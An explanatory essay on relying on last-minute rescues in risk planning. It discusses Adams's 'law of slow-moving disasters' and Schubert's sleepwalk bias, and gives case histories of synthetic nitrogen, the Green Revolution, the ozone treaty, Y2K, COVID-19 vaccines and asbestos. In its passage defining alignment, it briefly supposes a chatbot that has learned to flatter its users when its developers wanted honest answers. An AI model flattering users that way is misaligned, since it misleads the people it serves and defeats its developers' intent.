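# Counting on Last-Minute Technological Rescue in Risk Planning

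## What does it mean to count on a last-minute rescue?

A last-minute rescue is a correction that arrives after a danger is well advanced and shortly before the harm becomes severe or irreversible. Some rescues are technical, meaning that a new invention removes or offsets the danger. The usual example is synthetic fertiliser, which let farmers feed far more people than earlier writers on population had thought possible. Other rescues are social, meaning that people change their conduct, for example through a law, a treaty, a repair programme or the withdrawal of a product. The worldwide phase-out of the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer was a social rescue, though it also depended on chemists finding substitutes.

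People who plan for dangerous technologies disagree about how far they may rely on rescues like these. Civilisation has survived every danger so far, and many people infer that it will survive the next one too, whether that is a warmer climate, an engineered disease or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They usually make the point in passing, so it helps to write the steps out:

1. People foresaw serious dangers in the past.
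2. Each time, they acted or invented their way out before the worst happened.
3. The next danger is of the same kind.
4. A plan for the next danger may therefore assume that a rescue will come.

The claim that people escaped "each time" is stronger than the argument needs. Someone who concedes a few failures can still argue from a base rate, the share of cases in a set that had a given outcome. If 30 of the 100 restaurants that opened in a town last year have closed, the base rate of early closure there is 30 per cent. A high base rate of rescue would still be good news, but it applies to a new danger only if that danger belongs in the same set (the reference class) as the old ones. The third premise is that it does, and no reason is given for it.

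Premises about what people did also don't by themselves justify a conclusion about what a planner should leave out. If past rescues happened because thousands of engineers, officials and campaigners believed that nothing would save them unless they did the work, a planner who assumes another rescue removes part of what made the earlier ones happen.

### Adams, Schubert and Landau-Taylor

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, made the boldest version of the argument, which he called "Adams' Law of Slow-Moving Disasters": "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." The quote comes from a phone interview that appears in *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*, a blog review from about the start of 2014. Adams thought the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, was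 very probable, and he expected it to turn out all right because of his law.

Adams gave four dissimilar examples: the food shortage that people associate with Thomas Malthus, global nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil, and the national debt of the United States. Better farming did solve the food problem. The Cold War, though, ended when the Soviet Union fell apart, which surprised nearly everyone and which nobody had planned as a remedy. Before that, it had produced several near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not, such as when an officer correctly distrusts a false radar warning of a missile attack. On the debt, Adams pointed to a shrinking deficit, but a government with a shrinking deficit is still adding to its debt.

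How much Adams's law tells us depends on what "plenty of advance notice" means. Lead time is the time between the first credible warning and the point after which nobody can prevent serious harm. A programmer who noticed in 1985 that computers storing years as two digits would misread the year 2000 had a lead time of about fifteen years. Response time is the time people need to notice a danger, agree on action, develop a remedy and deploy it. For the same fault, that meant persuading managers to pay, finding the affected code, rewriting it and testing it. If "plenty of advance notice" means a lead time longer than the response time, Adams's law is close to a tautology, because it excludes any disaster that arrived before its remedy. It also doesn't help planners, whose main difficulty is finding out which of the two times is longer.

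If "plenty" just means many years, the law is a real claim about the world, and it looks false. *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (Harford, 2020) describes years of warnings that New Orleans would flood in a major hurricane. Newspapers had reported that the levees were inadequate, and in 2001 the federal emergency agency had ranked such a storm among the three most likely catastrophes facing the country. When the storm came, the city was not ready. Commenters on the interview with Adams offered tobacco, overfishing and the Atlantic slave trade as further counterexamples.

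One commenter objected that nobody had defined "fixed in time." Smoking, for example, might count as fixed once people in rich countries knew the risks and began to quit, or it might stay unfixed while deaths rise elsewhere. Another commenter replied that a problem isn't fixed if it is still getting worse, which seems right as a minimal test. Smoking failed that test for decades after doctors had established that it kills. The objection still has some force, because a count of rescues will be arbitrary unless whoever makes it states beforehand what the harm was and by what date the correction had to arrive.

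A problem that develops slowly may even be less likely to be corrected, because people may not use the extra time. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes "Slow Problems", in which small, hardly noticeable changes add up over decades or longer. Political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average and tend to treat such problems as low priority, if they notice them at all.

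In 2016, the philosopher Stefan Schubert made the more careful claim that people who forecast the future often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a bad outcome. He called this error "sleepwalk bias". His examples included Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution, and forecasts about resource shortages and Y2K, the two-digit-year problem. He suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions of what will happen with predictions of what will happen if nobody acts.

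Adams claimed that people always find a way. Schubert claimed only that one error, sleepwalk bias, makes forecasts too gloomy. He allowed that other errors might outweigh it, so the true risk could be higher than people think. He also warned that it would be dangerous to let the idea of sleepwalk bias reduce efforts against disasters that could end humanity. People can make a gloomy forecast wrong by acting out of fear, or a cheerful one wrong by relaxing.

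Schubert's evidence was a handful of examples. Measuring the bias would require collecting a representative sample of past warnings and checking how each turned out, which is hard because the memorable cases are the ones that come to mind. Schubert later added that people probably fail to distinguish situations where sleepwalking is likely from those where it is not. It matters whether people see the danger in time and whether they can then act on it. This refinement is more useful to a planner than the original claim because it replaces general optimism or pessimism with something that can be checked case by case.

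Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, focuses on the people who give the warnings. His April 2026 essay in Palladium magazine, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, is a history of popular beliefs that technology is about to destroy civilisation. He dates the first to the years just after the First World War, when politicians and novelists expected the next war to destroy Europe. Later fears were about nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution, global warming and, most recently, AI.

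He finds that each case follows much the same course. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went to its conceivable extreme, and within their stated assumptions they are usually right. Some of them then loosen those assumptions and vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years of waiting, the public loses interest, often even though no one has refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is to conclude that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

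Landau-Taylor does not promise a rescue, so his essay is not just a longer version of Adams's law. He accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time and that industrial technology may destroy civilisation one day, though he thinks the technology of 2026 is not especially close. He concludes that people should judge predictions of doom "on their technical merits" and accept only an argument with no missing steps. This gives readers reason to distrust popular doom stories as a class, but it doesn't justify skipping the technical assessment when planning.

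### Predictions and conditional warnings

Schubert's second cause, the confusion of predictions with conditional warnings, explains much of the quarrel. A conditional warning states what will happen unless people act to prevent it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports such a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that superhuman AI will do civilisation-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention". If governments and companies intervene and the damage never comes, people will probably say Amodei was wrong, even though his warning was consistent with that outcome.

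Malthus has been misremembered in a similar way. He argued that population would outrun food if it grew without limit, and he listed the checks, including late marriage, that prevent such growth. Later generations remember him as predicting that the world would starve.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two statements can lie. Let *a* be the chance that people act on a warning, *d*₁ the chance of disaster if they act, and *d*₀ the chance of disaster if they do not. The overall chance of disaster is then

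*a* × *d*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *d*₀.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 80 per cent if people do nothing (*d*₀) and 5 per cent if they act (*d*₁), and they are 90 per cent likely to act. The overall chance of disaster is then 4.5 + 8 = 12.5 per cent. "Disaster is 80 per cent likely if we do nothing" and "disaster is 12.5 per cent likely" are both correct, but a forecaster who gives 80 per cent as the overall probability commits Schubert's error. If people hear the lower figure and relax, so that the chance of action falls to 50 per cent, the risk rises to 2.5 + 40 = 42.5 per cent, even though the danger and the remedy haven't changed.

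The same numbers show why a heeded warning looks like a failed prediction. Suppose an observer thought a danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and then people acted on the warning and no disaster followed. That outcome was certain if the danger was imaginary, but it was still 95 per cent likely if the danger was real, because the remedy works well. By Bayes' rule, the observer's confidence that the danger was real should fall only from 50 per cent to just under 49, even though the quiet outcome feels like a refutation.

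This is also a problem for people who give warnings. If the absence of a disaster cannot refute their warnings, it cannot vindicate them either, and anyone can claim to have averted anything. In *The Dilbert Blog* (2008), Adams imagined a doomsday cult explaining, the morning after the predicted end, that a comet really had been on its way "but we prayed it off course".

The ozone case differs from the comet case because the evidence of danger does not depend on the outcome. In *Earth Day, Doomsday, and Chicken Little*, Aaronson recounts how Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin investigated an apparent error in Antarctic readings in 1985 and found that more than half the ozone there was disappearing between September and December. They measured the harm while it was happening. Crediting a rescue requires that kind of evidence for the danger, as well as some reason to think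 the remedy stopped it.

### Never real, averted, or safe to leave alone

People who say "we have heard all this before" may mean that the earlier danger was never real, that it was real and people averted it, or that the next danger will pass without special effort. These claims need different evidence, and the first two can't both be true of the same danger.

People often confuse real rescues with false alarms, which are warnings about dangers that later evidence shows were not there. Greenspun (2011), in *Bullets that we've dodged as a species*, lists together a cancer epidemic from the pesticide DDT, nuclear war with the Soviet Union, mass famine and the exhaustion of minerals. The DDT epidemic was a false alarm, so there was nothing to dodge, whereas the Soviet missiles certainly existed. Adams also confused the two in a blog post on global warming, which the American advocacy group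 FreedomWorks reproduces on its page *The Future?*. He credited people with real rescues, writing that every other predicted doom had failed to happen "because of human resourcefulness", but used this to argue that those who foresee doom from warming had not made their case.

Landau-Taylor's history contains the same mixture, but he supplies the facts needed to sort it. He writes that industry solved the pollution problem with tools such as air scrubbers and lined landfills, and that most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory during the 1970s. The smog was real and governments forced industry to clean it up, so these cases should not be counted among warnings that were mistaken about the danger, even if the people who predicted a poisoned, uninhabitable planet exaggerated it.

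A different choice of cases gives nearly the opposite tally. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay answering people who dismiss AI researchers as "doomsday prophets", includes a short count by Will Petillo. He leaves out religious prophecy and keeps only warnings that a large share of the relevant experts supported. Of the four that remain, he marks the Malthusian crisis as false and the ozone hole and nuclear war as true but averted, and he thinks people have probably averted climate change in large part. He concludes that expert-backed warnings usually describe real threats and that people are still here because of active effort. Petillo says that he worked from memory and that his verdicts are subjective, and four cases are too few to settle much. His count hardly conflicts with Landau-Taylor's history, though, because it covers warnings that experts endorsed, while the history covers fears that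 the public took up.

A false alarm is some reason to trust the next similar warning less, while an averted danger is a reason to trust it more and to fund the response. Neither shows that the next danger will pass without special effort. Evidence for that would have to come from real dangers that people escaped while going about their ordinary business. Resource scarcity is the best candidate, because when a metal or fuel runs short, its price rises and companies look for more of it, or for a substitute, for profit. Pollution did not correct itself this way, since a factory owner saves money by letting the smoke out.

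Applied to AI, the argument is that people learned to control the new dangers of earlier inventions and will learn to control those of AI too. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued this in July 2023. Kelly's *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can’t handle* reports that he compared AI to the car, which led people to adopt seat belts. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'* (2023) quotes his closing line that "the best reason to believe that we can manage the risks" is that people have done so before.

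The risks Gates discussed in 2023 included misinformation and lost jobs. Much of the worry about more advanced systems concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users, when its developers wanted honest answers, is a mild example of misalignment. In an essay that Fortune (2026) covered in August 2026, Gates wrote that he had wished for faster innovation for as long as he could remember, but now believed "we need time to prepare" for social, political and economic upheaval.

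## What happened in the cases most often cited as rescues?

People who expect a rescue tend to think of the same few cases: synthetic fertiliser, the Green Revolution in farming, the ozone layer, the Y2K repairs and the COVID-19 vaccines. All five ended better than somebody had predicted, but for planning, the timing matters more than the outcome. A planner needs to know when someone first gave a credible warning, when work on the remedy began (often for an unrelated reason), when the remedy reached the people who needed it, and who suffered before it did. A planner also needs to know how much luck contributed, because a plan can't rely on it.

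### Nitrogen from the air

Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen, but most crops can use it only after it has been "fixed", or combined with hydrogen or oxygen. Nineteenth-century farmers got fixed nitrogen from manure, from clover and beans, which have nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their roots, and increasingly from sodium nitrate mined in the Chilean desert.

In September 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned of a coming wheat shortage in *Address of the President before the British Association*. *The Wheat Problem*, a review of the book he made from the speech, gives his reasoning. The world's wheat eaters had grown from about 370 million in 1870 to more than 500 million. The land that could grow wheat was limited, and if that growth continued, the supply would fall seriously short by 1931. He therefore argued that chemists should learn to fix nitrogen from the air.

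Some of Crookes's contemporaries were skeptical. The Spectator compared him with the economist William Stanley Jevons, who had made "sensational predictions" about coal in 1865. John Bennett Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert, two of the leading agricultural scientists of the day, did not share Crookes's anxiety either.

The first attempts at a remedy went badly. In 1900 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought he had made ammonia from its elements, until Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the company BASF, showed that the nitrogen had come from impurities in Ostwald's iron. A year later, in Paris, Henry Le Chatelier abandoned his own attempt after an explosion. Norwegian engineers did better with an electric arc, which burns nitrogen and oxygen together much as lightning does, and in 1905 they founded the company Norsk Hydro to use the process. The process worked, but it used so much electricity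 that it was profitable only beside a large waterfall.

The reaction that eventually won is easy to write down and hard to run:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen gives off heat, so at high temperatures the ammonia breaks down, while at low temperatures the nitrogen hardly reacts. Pressure helps, because the reaction turns four molecules into two. Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, measured the yield at around 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure in 1904 and 1905, found a tiny fraction of one per cent, and saw no commercial future in it. He might have dropped the work if Walther Nernst, a more famous colleague, had not publicly disputed his figures in 1907. Haber then went back to the problem with his assistant Robert Le Rossignol, this time at high pressure. In July 1909 they showed BASF's chemists a tabletop apparatus that dripped liquid ammonia.

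Bosch then needed four years to scale it up to a factory. Hot hydrogen made his steel vessels brittle until they burst, so he lined them with soft iron. His colleague Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of trials to find a cheap catalyst that could replace Haber's rare osmium. The plant at Oppau opened in September 1913, fifteen years after Crookes's speech and eighteen years before the shortage he had predicted.

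When 1931 came, the world had a wheat glut and farmers were going bankrupt. Synthetic nitrogen contributed little to the glut. Farmers in North America, Argentina and Australia had ploughed up new land, and tractors had freed fields that used to feed horses. According to The Spectator's report of the speech, Crookes had considered and dismissed the idea that the United States, Russia, Canada and Australia could keep pace. He also underestimated how long the nitrate mines would last. *1900 On the brink of famine*, a history by the Norwegian company Hydro, still maintains that people could calculate "with reasonable accuracy" when the natural deposits would run out, yet Chile is mining nitrate today.

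So the best-known technical rescue did not prevent the shortage that prompted it. Farmers began to use synthetic nitrogen on a very large scale only after the Second World War. The geographer Vaclav Smil estimated in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) that about two-fifths of the people alive at the end of the twentieth century depended on it for food.

The Haber-Bosch process also did harm. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in the First World War, BASF turned its ammonia into nitrates for explosives, which very probably lengthened the war. In 1921 a store of fertiliser at Oppau exploded and killed more than 500 people.

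### Wheat, rice and *The Population Bomb*

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* by declaring the battle to feed humanity over. He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", regardless of any emergency programmes started now. Unlike Crookes's forecast, Ehrlich's cannot be defended as a conditional warning that people heeded, because he had said it was too late for action to prevent the deaths.

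By then the remedy was more than twenty years old. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government had started a programme to improve Mexico's crops in 1943, and the plant pathologist Norman Borlaug joined it in 1944. They were worried about Mexico's own food supply, because a fungus called stem rust kept ruining its wheat and the country imported a large part of what it ate. William Vogt's *Road to Survival*, the bestseller that made global overpopulation a popular fear after the war, came out later, in 1948.

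Borlaug wanted to breed more than one generation of wheat a year. He grew a winter crop in the lowlands of Sonora, carried the seed to the highlands near Mexico City for a summer crop, and then carried that seed back. Many wheats flower only when the days reach a certain length, and such plants could not survive this routine. He unintentionally produced wheat that would grow at almost any latitude.

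The other half of the remedy was a short wheat from Japan. If a farmer gives traditional wheat a lot of nitrogen, the heads grow so heavy that the tall stalks fall over. An American adviser to the occupation government sent the short variety, Norin 10, home in 1946. Orville Vogel crossed it with American wheats in Washington State, and Borlaug obtained some of the seed in the early 1950s. He released his short, rust-resistant varieties in 1962. They reached their full yields only with plenty of fertiliser and water, so this rescue depended on the nitrogen factories.

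India soon needed the seed. The monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the country relied on American grain shipments, which at their peak took about a fifth of the US wheat crop. In 1966 India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. During the same period, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines was spreading a short variety of rice across Asia. The head of the US aid agency, William Gaud, called this a "green revolution" in March 1968, about two months before Ehrlich's book appeared.

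Famines did occur in the 1970s, in the Sahel and Ethiopia in the first half of the decade, in Bangladesh in 1974, and in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Estimates vary widely, but the combined toll was in the millions at most, far short of hundreds of millions. More food would not by itself have saved everyone who died. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974 than in the years just before and after. Floods had cost labourers their wages just as the price of rice jumped, so they could not afford the food that was available.

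AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), a review of about twenty historical attempts to prepare for distant problems, lists Ehrlich's book among efforts that rested on "highly dubious predictions". Its author spent only roughly half an hour on each case, so the verdict is weak evidence on its own, but the death tolls support it.

It is harder to say how many people would have died without the new seed. The rains returned in 1967 and helped the record harvest of 1968, the United States happened to have surplus grain, and birth rates soon began to fall in much of the world. India could also have kept importing grain as long as someone would give it credit. Borlaug claimed less than his admirers do. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he called the green revolution a temporary success that had won humanity "a breathing space".

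### The ozone layer

For the ozone layer, the warning came from laboratory chemistry, before anyone had seen any damage. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked what became of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which is why manufacturers liked them. Molina and Rowland worked out that the gases must therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

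Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The Option Space, a newsletter that examines how past disasters led to treaties, writes that the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for the next ten years. That is mostly right, although the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, as did a few other countries. Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s that growth had offset much of the reduction.

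Meanwhile, the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. Before 1979 nobody had observed a value below 220. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) lists each year's lowest reading, which fell from 194 in 1979 to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985, when the British Antarctic Survey reported the thinning. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, but the readings kept falling, to 73 in 1994, because CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere and last for decades.

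The hole added urgency to negotiations that were already under way and rested on Molina and Rowland's theory, although people often say it frightened governments into action. Governments had signed a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before the British paper came out. When they signed the Protocol, scientists had still not settled what was causing the hole, and the decisive results from research flights over Antarctica came out shortly afterwards.

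The Option Space also says that the chemical company DuPont "had developed profitable CFC alternatives" by then. This overstates how ready the alternatives were. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, largely dropped the work around 1980 when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, saying that it would need about five years and a reason to invest, which the treaty gave it. The treaty was too weak at first, since halving CFC production would still have let chlorine build up. The parties agreed in 1990 to a full phase-out and brought the date forward in 1992.

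*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) describes a computer simulation of the "world avoided", in which ozone-depleting chemicals keep increasing by about 3 per cent a year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing by 2058. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern summer at middle latitudes. By 2065, two-thirds of the ozone layer is gone, according to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, and DNA-damaging radiation is up by more than 500 per cent, according to NASA.

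These results are good evidence that the danger was real, but weaker evidence of what the treaty prevented, because in the simulation nobody acts for almost eighty years while the sunburn gets worse. Schubert would call this inaction sleepwalking. Without the 1987 treaty, it is more plausible that countries would have signed one in 1997 or 2007, and the delay would have meant more skin cancer but probably no collapse.

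Later research avoids some of this problem by looking at years that have already passed. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Nature Communications*, calculated that without the Protocol the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013 and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. Paul Young and colleagues (2021), in *Nature*, extended the simulation to plants and found that ultraviolet damage would have made them absorb much less carbon dioxide.

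The outcome for the ozone layer depended partly on luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. Industry could have based its refrigerants and sprays on bromine, and Crutzen said this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky". No later effort could have made up for that damage, because there would have been almost no lead time.

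The ozone layer is recovering slowly. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official 2022 assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

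The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around the pole and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the ozone treaty, notes that the hole was large in area but shallower than the worst ones of the early 2000s.

An exemption in the Protocol may matter more than one bad winter. It allows factories to use ozone-destroying chemicals as raw material for other products, because negotiators believed that only about 0.5 per cent leaked and that the use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports an April 2026 study which found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent now leaks. At current rates, the leaks would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven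 years, to around 2073. That implies recovery around 2066 without the leaks, much later than WMO's 2040 for the world outside the poles, so the length of the delay is probably more informative than the date.

### Y2K

Programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits to save expensive memory. The American computer scientist Bob Bemer warned in print in 1971 that this would cause trouble at the end of the century. Few managers cared, partly because they expected to replace their programs long before then. The warning many people in the industry remember is a 1993 *Computerworld* article by Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant. Most of the repair work took place between about 1996 and the end of 1999.

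The repair needed no new science. Programmers searched old code for dates and either widened the year field to four digits or used "windowing", a rule by which the computer reads, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The work was difficult because there was so much code. A large bank had tens of millions of lines, some in languages its younger staff had never learned.

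The Year 2000 bug was real and caused failures before the deadline. In the mid-1990s a grocer in Michigan found that his tills crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000, and he sued the supplier. A few errors also got through after the deadline. American military officials lost images from some spy satellites over the New Year weekend, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and sent more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

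Some critics doubt there was ever a disaster to avert. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that fixing the Y2K problem would cost 300 to 600 billion dollars worldwide, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about 100 billion. The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), argued that much of this was wasted. Countries and organisations that had done little got through the night about as well as those that had spent heavily. Critics usually cite Italy, Russia and South Korea, along with many American schools and small firms. They argue that most organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

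This is better evidence than the other four cases offer because some people applied the remedy and others largely didn't, which is close to an experiment. But the comparison is flawed. An Italian company that ignored the problem still ran software that American suppliers had corrected, and dealt with banks and airlines that had tested their systems. Countries that spent little also tended to use fewer computers for anything vital, and several of them did a good deal of work in the last months, after others had found out which systems needed it.

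Both sides probably have a point. Few engineers would want to learn from a failure that an air-traffic or power system can't handle the date, but an invoicing system that printed the wrong year could have been repaired afterwards without much harm. Quiggin's comparison suggests that systems that could safely be repaired after failing were much more common than the publicity implied. It doesn't show that critical systems such as air-traffic control would have been all right if everybody had waited.

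AI Impacts judged that Y2K "was easy to address, even without taking action until relatively shortly before the event". That fits the record. It helped that people knew the date of the failure decades in advance and that managers could test a system by setting its clock forward. Because 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, repair teams also had a weekend before most offices opened.

### COVID-19 vaccines

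Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finished designing a vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence was released. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

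Most of the inventing behind the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was done before 2020, even though they seem the best evidence that people can invent a remedy in an emergency. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the "spike" that the virus uses to enter cells. Researchers showed in 1990 that injected mRNA could make a mouse's muscle produce a chosen protein. The mRNA also provoked inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that a small chemical change to the molecule largely prevented it. Other researchers had spent decades developing tiny bubbles of fat that carry such molecules into cells, and a drug that used them reached the market in 2018.

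The last piece was a stable form of the spike protein, which changes shape as the virus enters a cell. Antibodies against the wrong shape work poorly. After the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and the appearance of a related disease, MERS, in 2012, a group of American researchers looked for a way to keep the spike from changing shape. By 2017 they had found that swapping two of its amino acids worked. In January 2020, vaccine designers could make the same swap in the new virus's spike straight away.

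These earlier outbreaks were also a warning, which governments used poorly. In 2016, Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, vaccine researchers in Texas, had a candidate SARS vaccine ready to test in people but could not find the money, because interest in coronaviruses had faded.

Other things went well in 2020 that might not have. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build factories during the trials. The trials finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast. A trial has to wait until enough participants fall ill to compare the vaccine with the placebo, and Pfizer's reached 170 cases by November. The virus was also a fairly easy target for a vaccine, unlike HIV. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than four decades later none has been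 licensed.

Covid-19 had already done severe harm when vaccination began. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 4.5 million excess deaths in 2020 and more than 10 million in 2021, while countries were still competing for doses. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved range from just over a million to nearly 20 million. In *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination*, Oliver Watson, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines saved 14.4 million lives in the first year alone based on officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated about 2.5 million for the whole period from 2020 to 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They assumed that infection was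 less deadly than Watson's group did, especially after the milder Omicron variant arrived. Watson's group also assumed that without vaccines people would have behaved much as they actually did, even as deaths mounted, and the ozone simulation has the same weakness.

### How late was the help, and how new?

| Case | First credible warning | Work on the remedy begins | Deployment | Harm in the meantime | What chance contributed |
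|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 1898 | 1900–1904 | 1913; mass use after 1945 | No wheat famine; ammonia for explosives | New farmland covered the gap until 1931 |
| Green Revolution | Late 1940s; alarm peaks 1967–68 | 1943–44 | Mexico from the 1950s; South Asia 1965–70 | Famines that killed millions, several due to war or lost wages | Seed that suited almost any latitude; better rains in 1967 |
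| Ozone | 1974 | 1970s, with a pause in the early 1980s | Treaty 1987; phase-out in rich countries by 1996 | Yearly Antarctic hole until about 2066 | Industry used chlorine rather than bromine |
| Y2K | 1971 | Mostly from 1996 | By the end of 1999 | Scattered errors | A deadline that fell on a Saturday |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 2003 | 1990 for mRNA; after 2012 for the spike | From December 2020 | About 4.5 million excess deaths in 2020, over 10 million in 2021 | A virus that was easy to vaccinate against |

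Only Y2K was clearly a last-minute rescue, and the size of the danger is more in doubt there than in the other cases. India in 1966 arguably counts, because the new seed arrived between two failed harvests, but American grain kept people alive until the new crop grew. The Oppau plant opened eighteen years before Crookes's deadline. The ozone treaty came decades before the simulated collapse, though too late to prevent the Antarctic hole. The vaccines were developed very quickly but still arrived after the harm had become severe.

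Three of the five cases (wheat, ozone and the vaccines) relied on work that began long before the alarm peaked. Fixing Y2K took a lot of work but no new discovery. Nitrogen is the only case in which people invented the remedy after hearing the alarm, and by Crookes's estimate they had 33 years.

The people who started early seldom did so because they foresaw the danger. AI Impacts looked for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wider scientific concern or feedback on whether they were succeeding, and found no clear example among about twenty leads. Molina and Rowland did foresee the danger they worked on, but Borlaug was trying to save Mexico's wheat from a fungus, and much of the early work on mRNA had nothing to do with coronaviruses.

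## How often were dangers corrected too late, or never real?

Synthetic fertiliser and the ozone treaty are famous partly because they turned out fairly well. Estimating how often a rescue comes also requires counting the dangers that people corrected too late and the alarms that were wrong. Both are hard to count because historians disagree about which early warnings were credible, and a law may come decades before people are safe.

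### Asbestos, leaded petrol and cod

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that builders and shipyards used as insulation for most of the twentieth century. Commercial mining began in 1878. By 1898 the British factory inspectorate had named asbestos one of the year's four most serious dusts and had found injuries to lungs and bronchial tubes, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001). In 1906 French inspectors reported 16 deaths in the first five years of one asbestos textile factory.

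Britain first regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931. It banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999, 101 years after the inspectors' warning. People are still dying from fibres they breathed in before the bans, because mesothelioma, a cancer of the lung lining caused by asbestos, usually takes thirty years or more to appear. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos at work. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe a surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 after breathing dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the Middlesex Hospital in London.

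Not everyone accepts 1898 as the starting date. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that "opportunities for discovery and prevention of asbestos disease were badly missed", but the historian Peter Bartrip, in *Too little too late*, thinks complaints about a long delay rest on hindsight. He finds only isolated references to the danger before the late 1920s, with no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for regulation. Newman Taylor, in *The Asbestos Story*, dates public awareness to 1924, when Nellie Kershaw, who had spun asbestos yarn for seven years, died at 33 and a pathologist found the fibres in her scarred lungs.

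If Bartrip's dating is right, the government made its first asbestos rules within a few years of good evidence. But those rules covered only some factory work and did little for the people who fitted insulation in ships and buildings. Britain's annual deaths from mesothelioma kept rising until the 2010s. Even counting from the late 1920s, the full ban took about seventy years.

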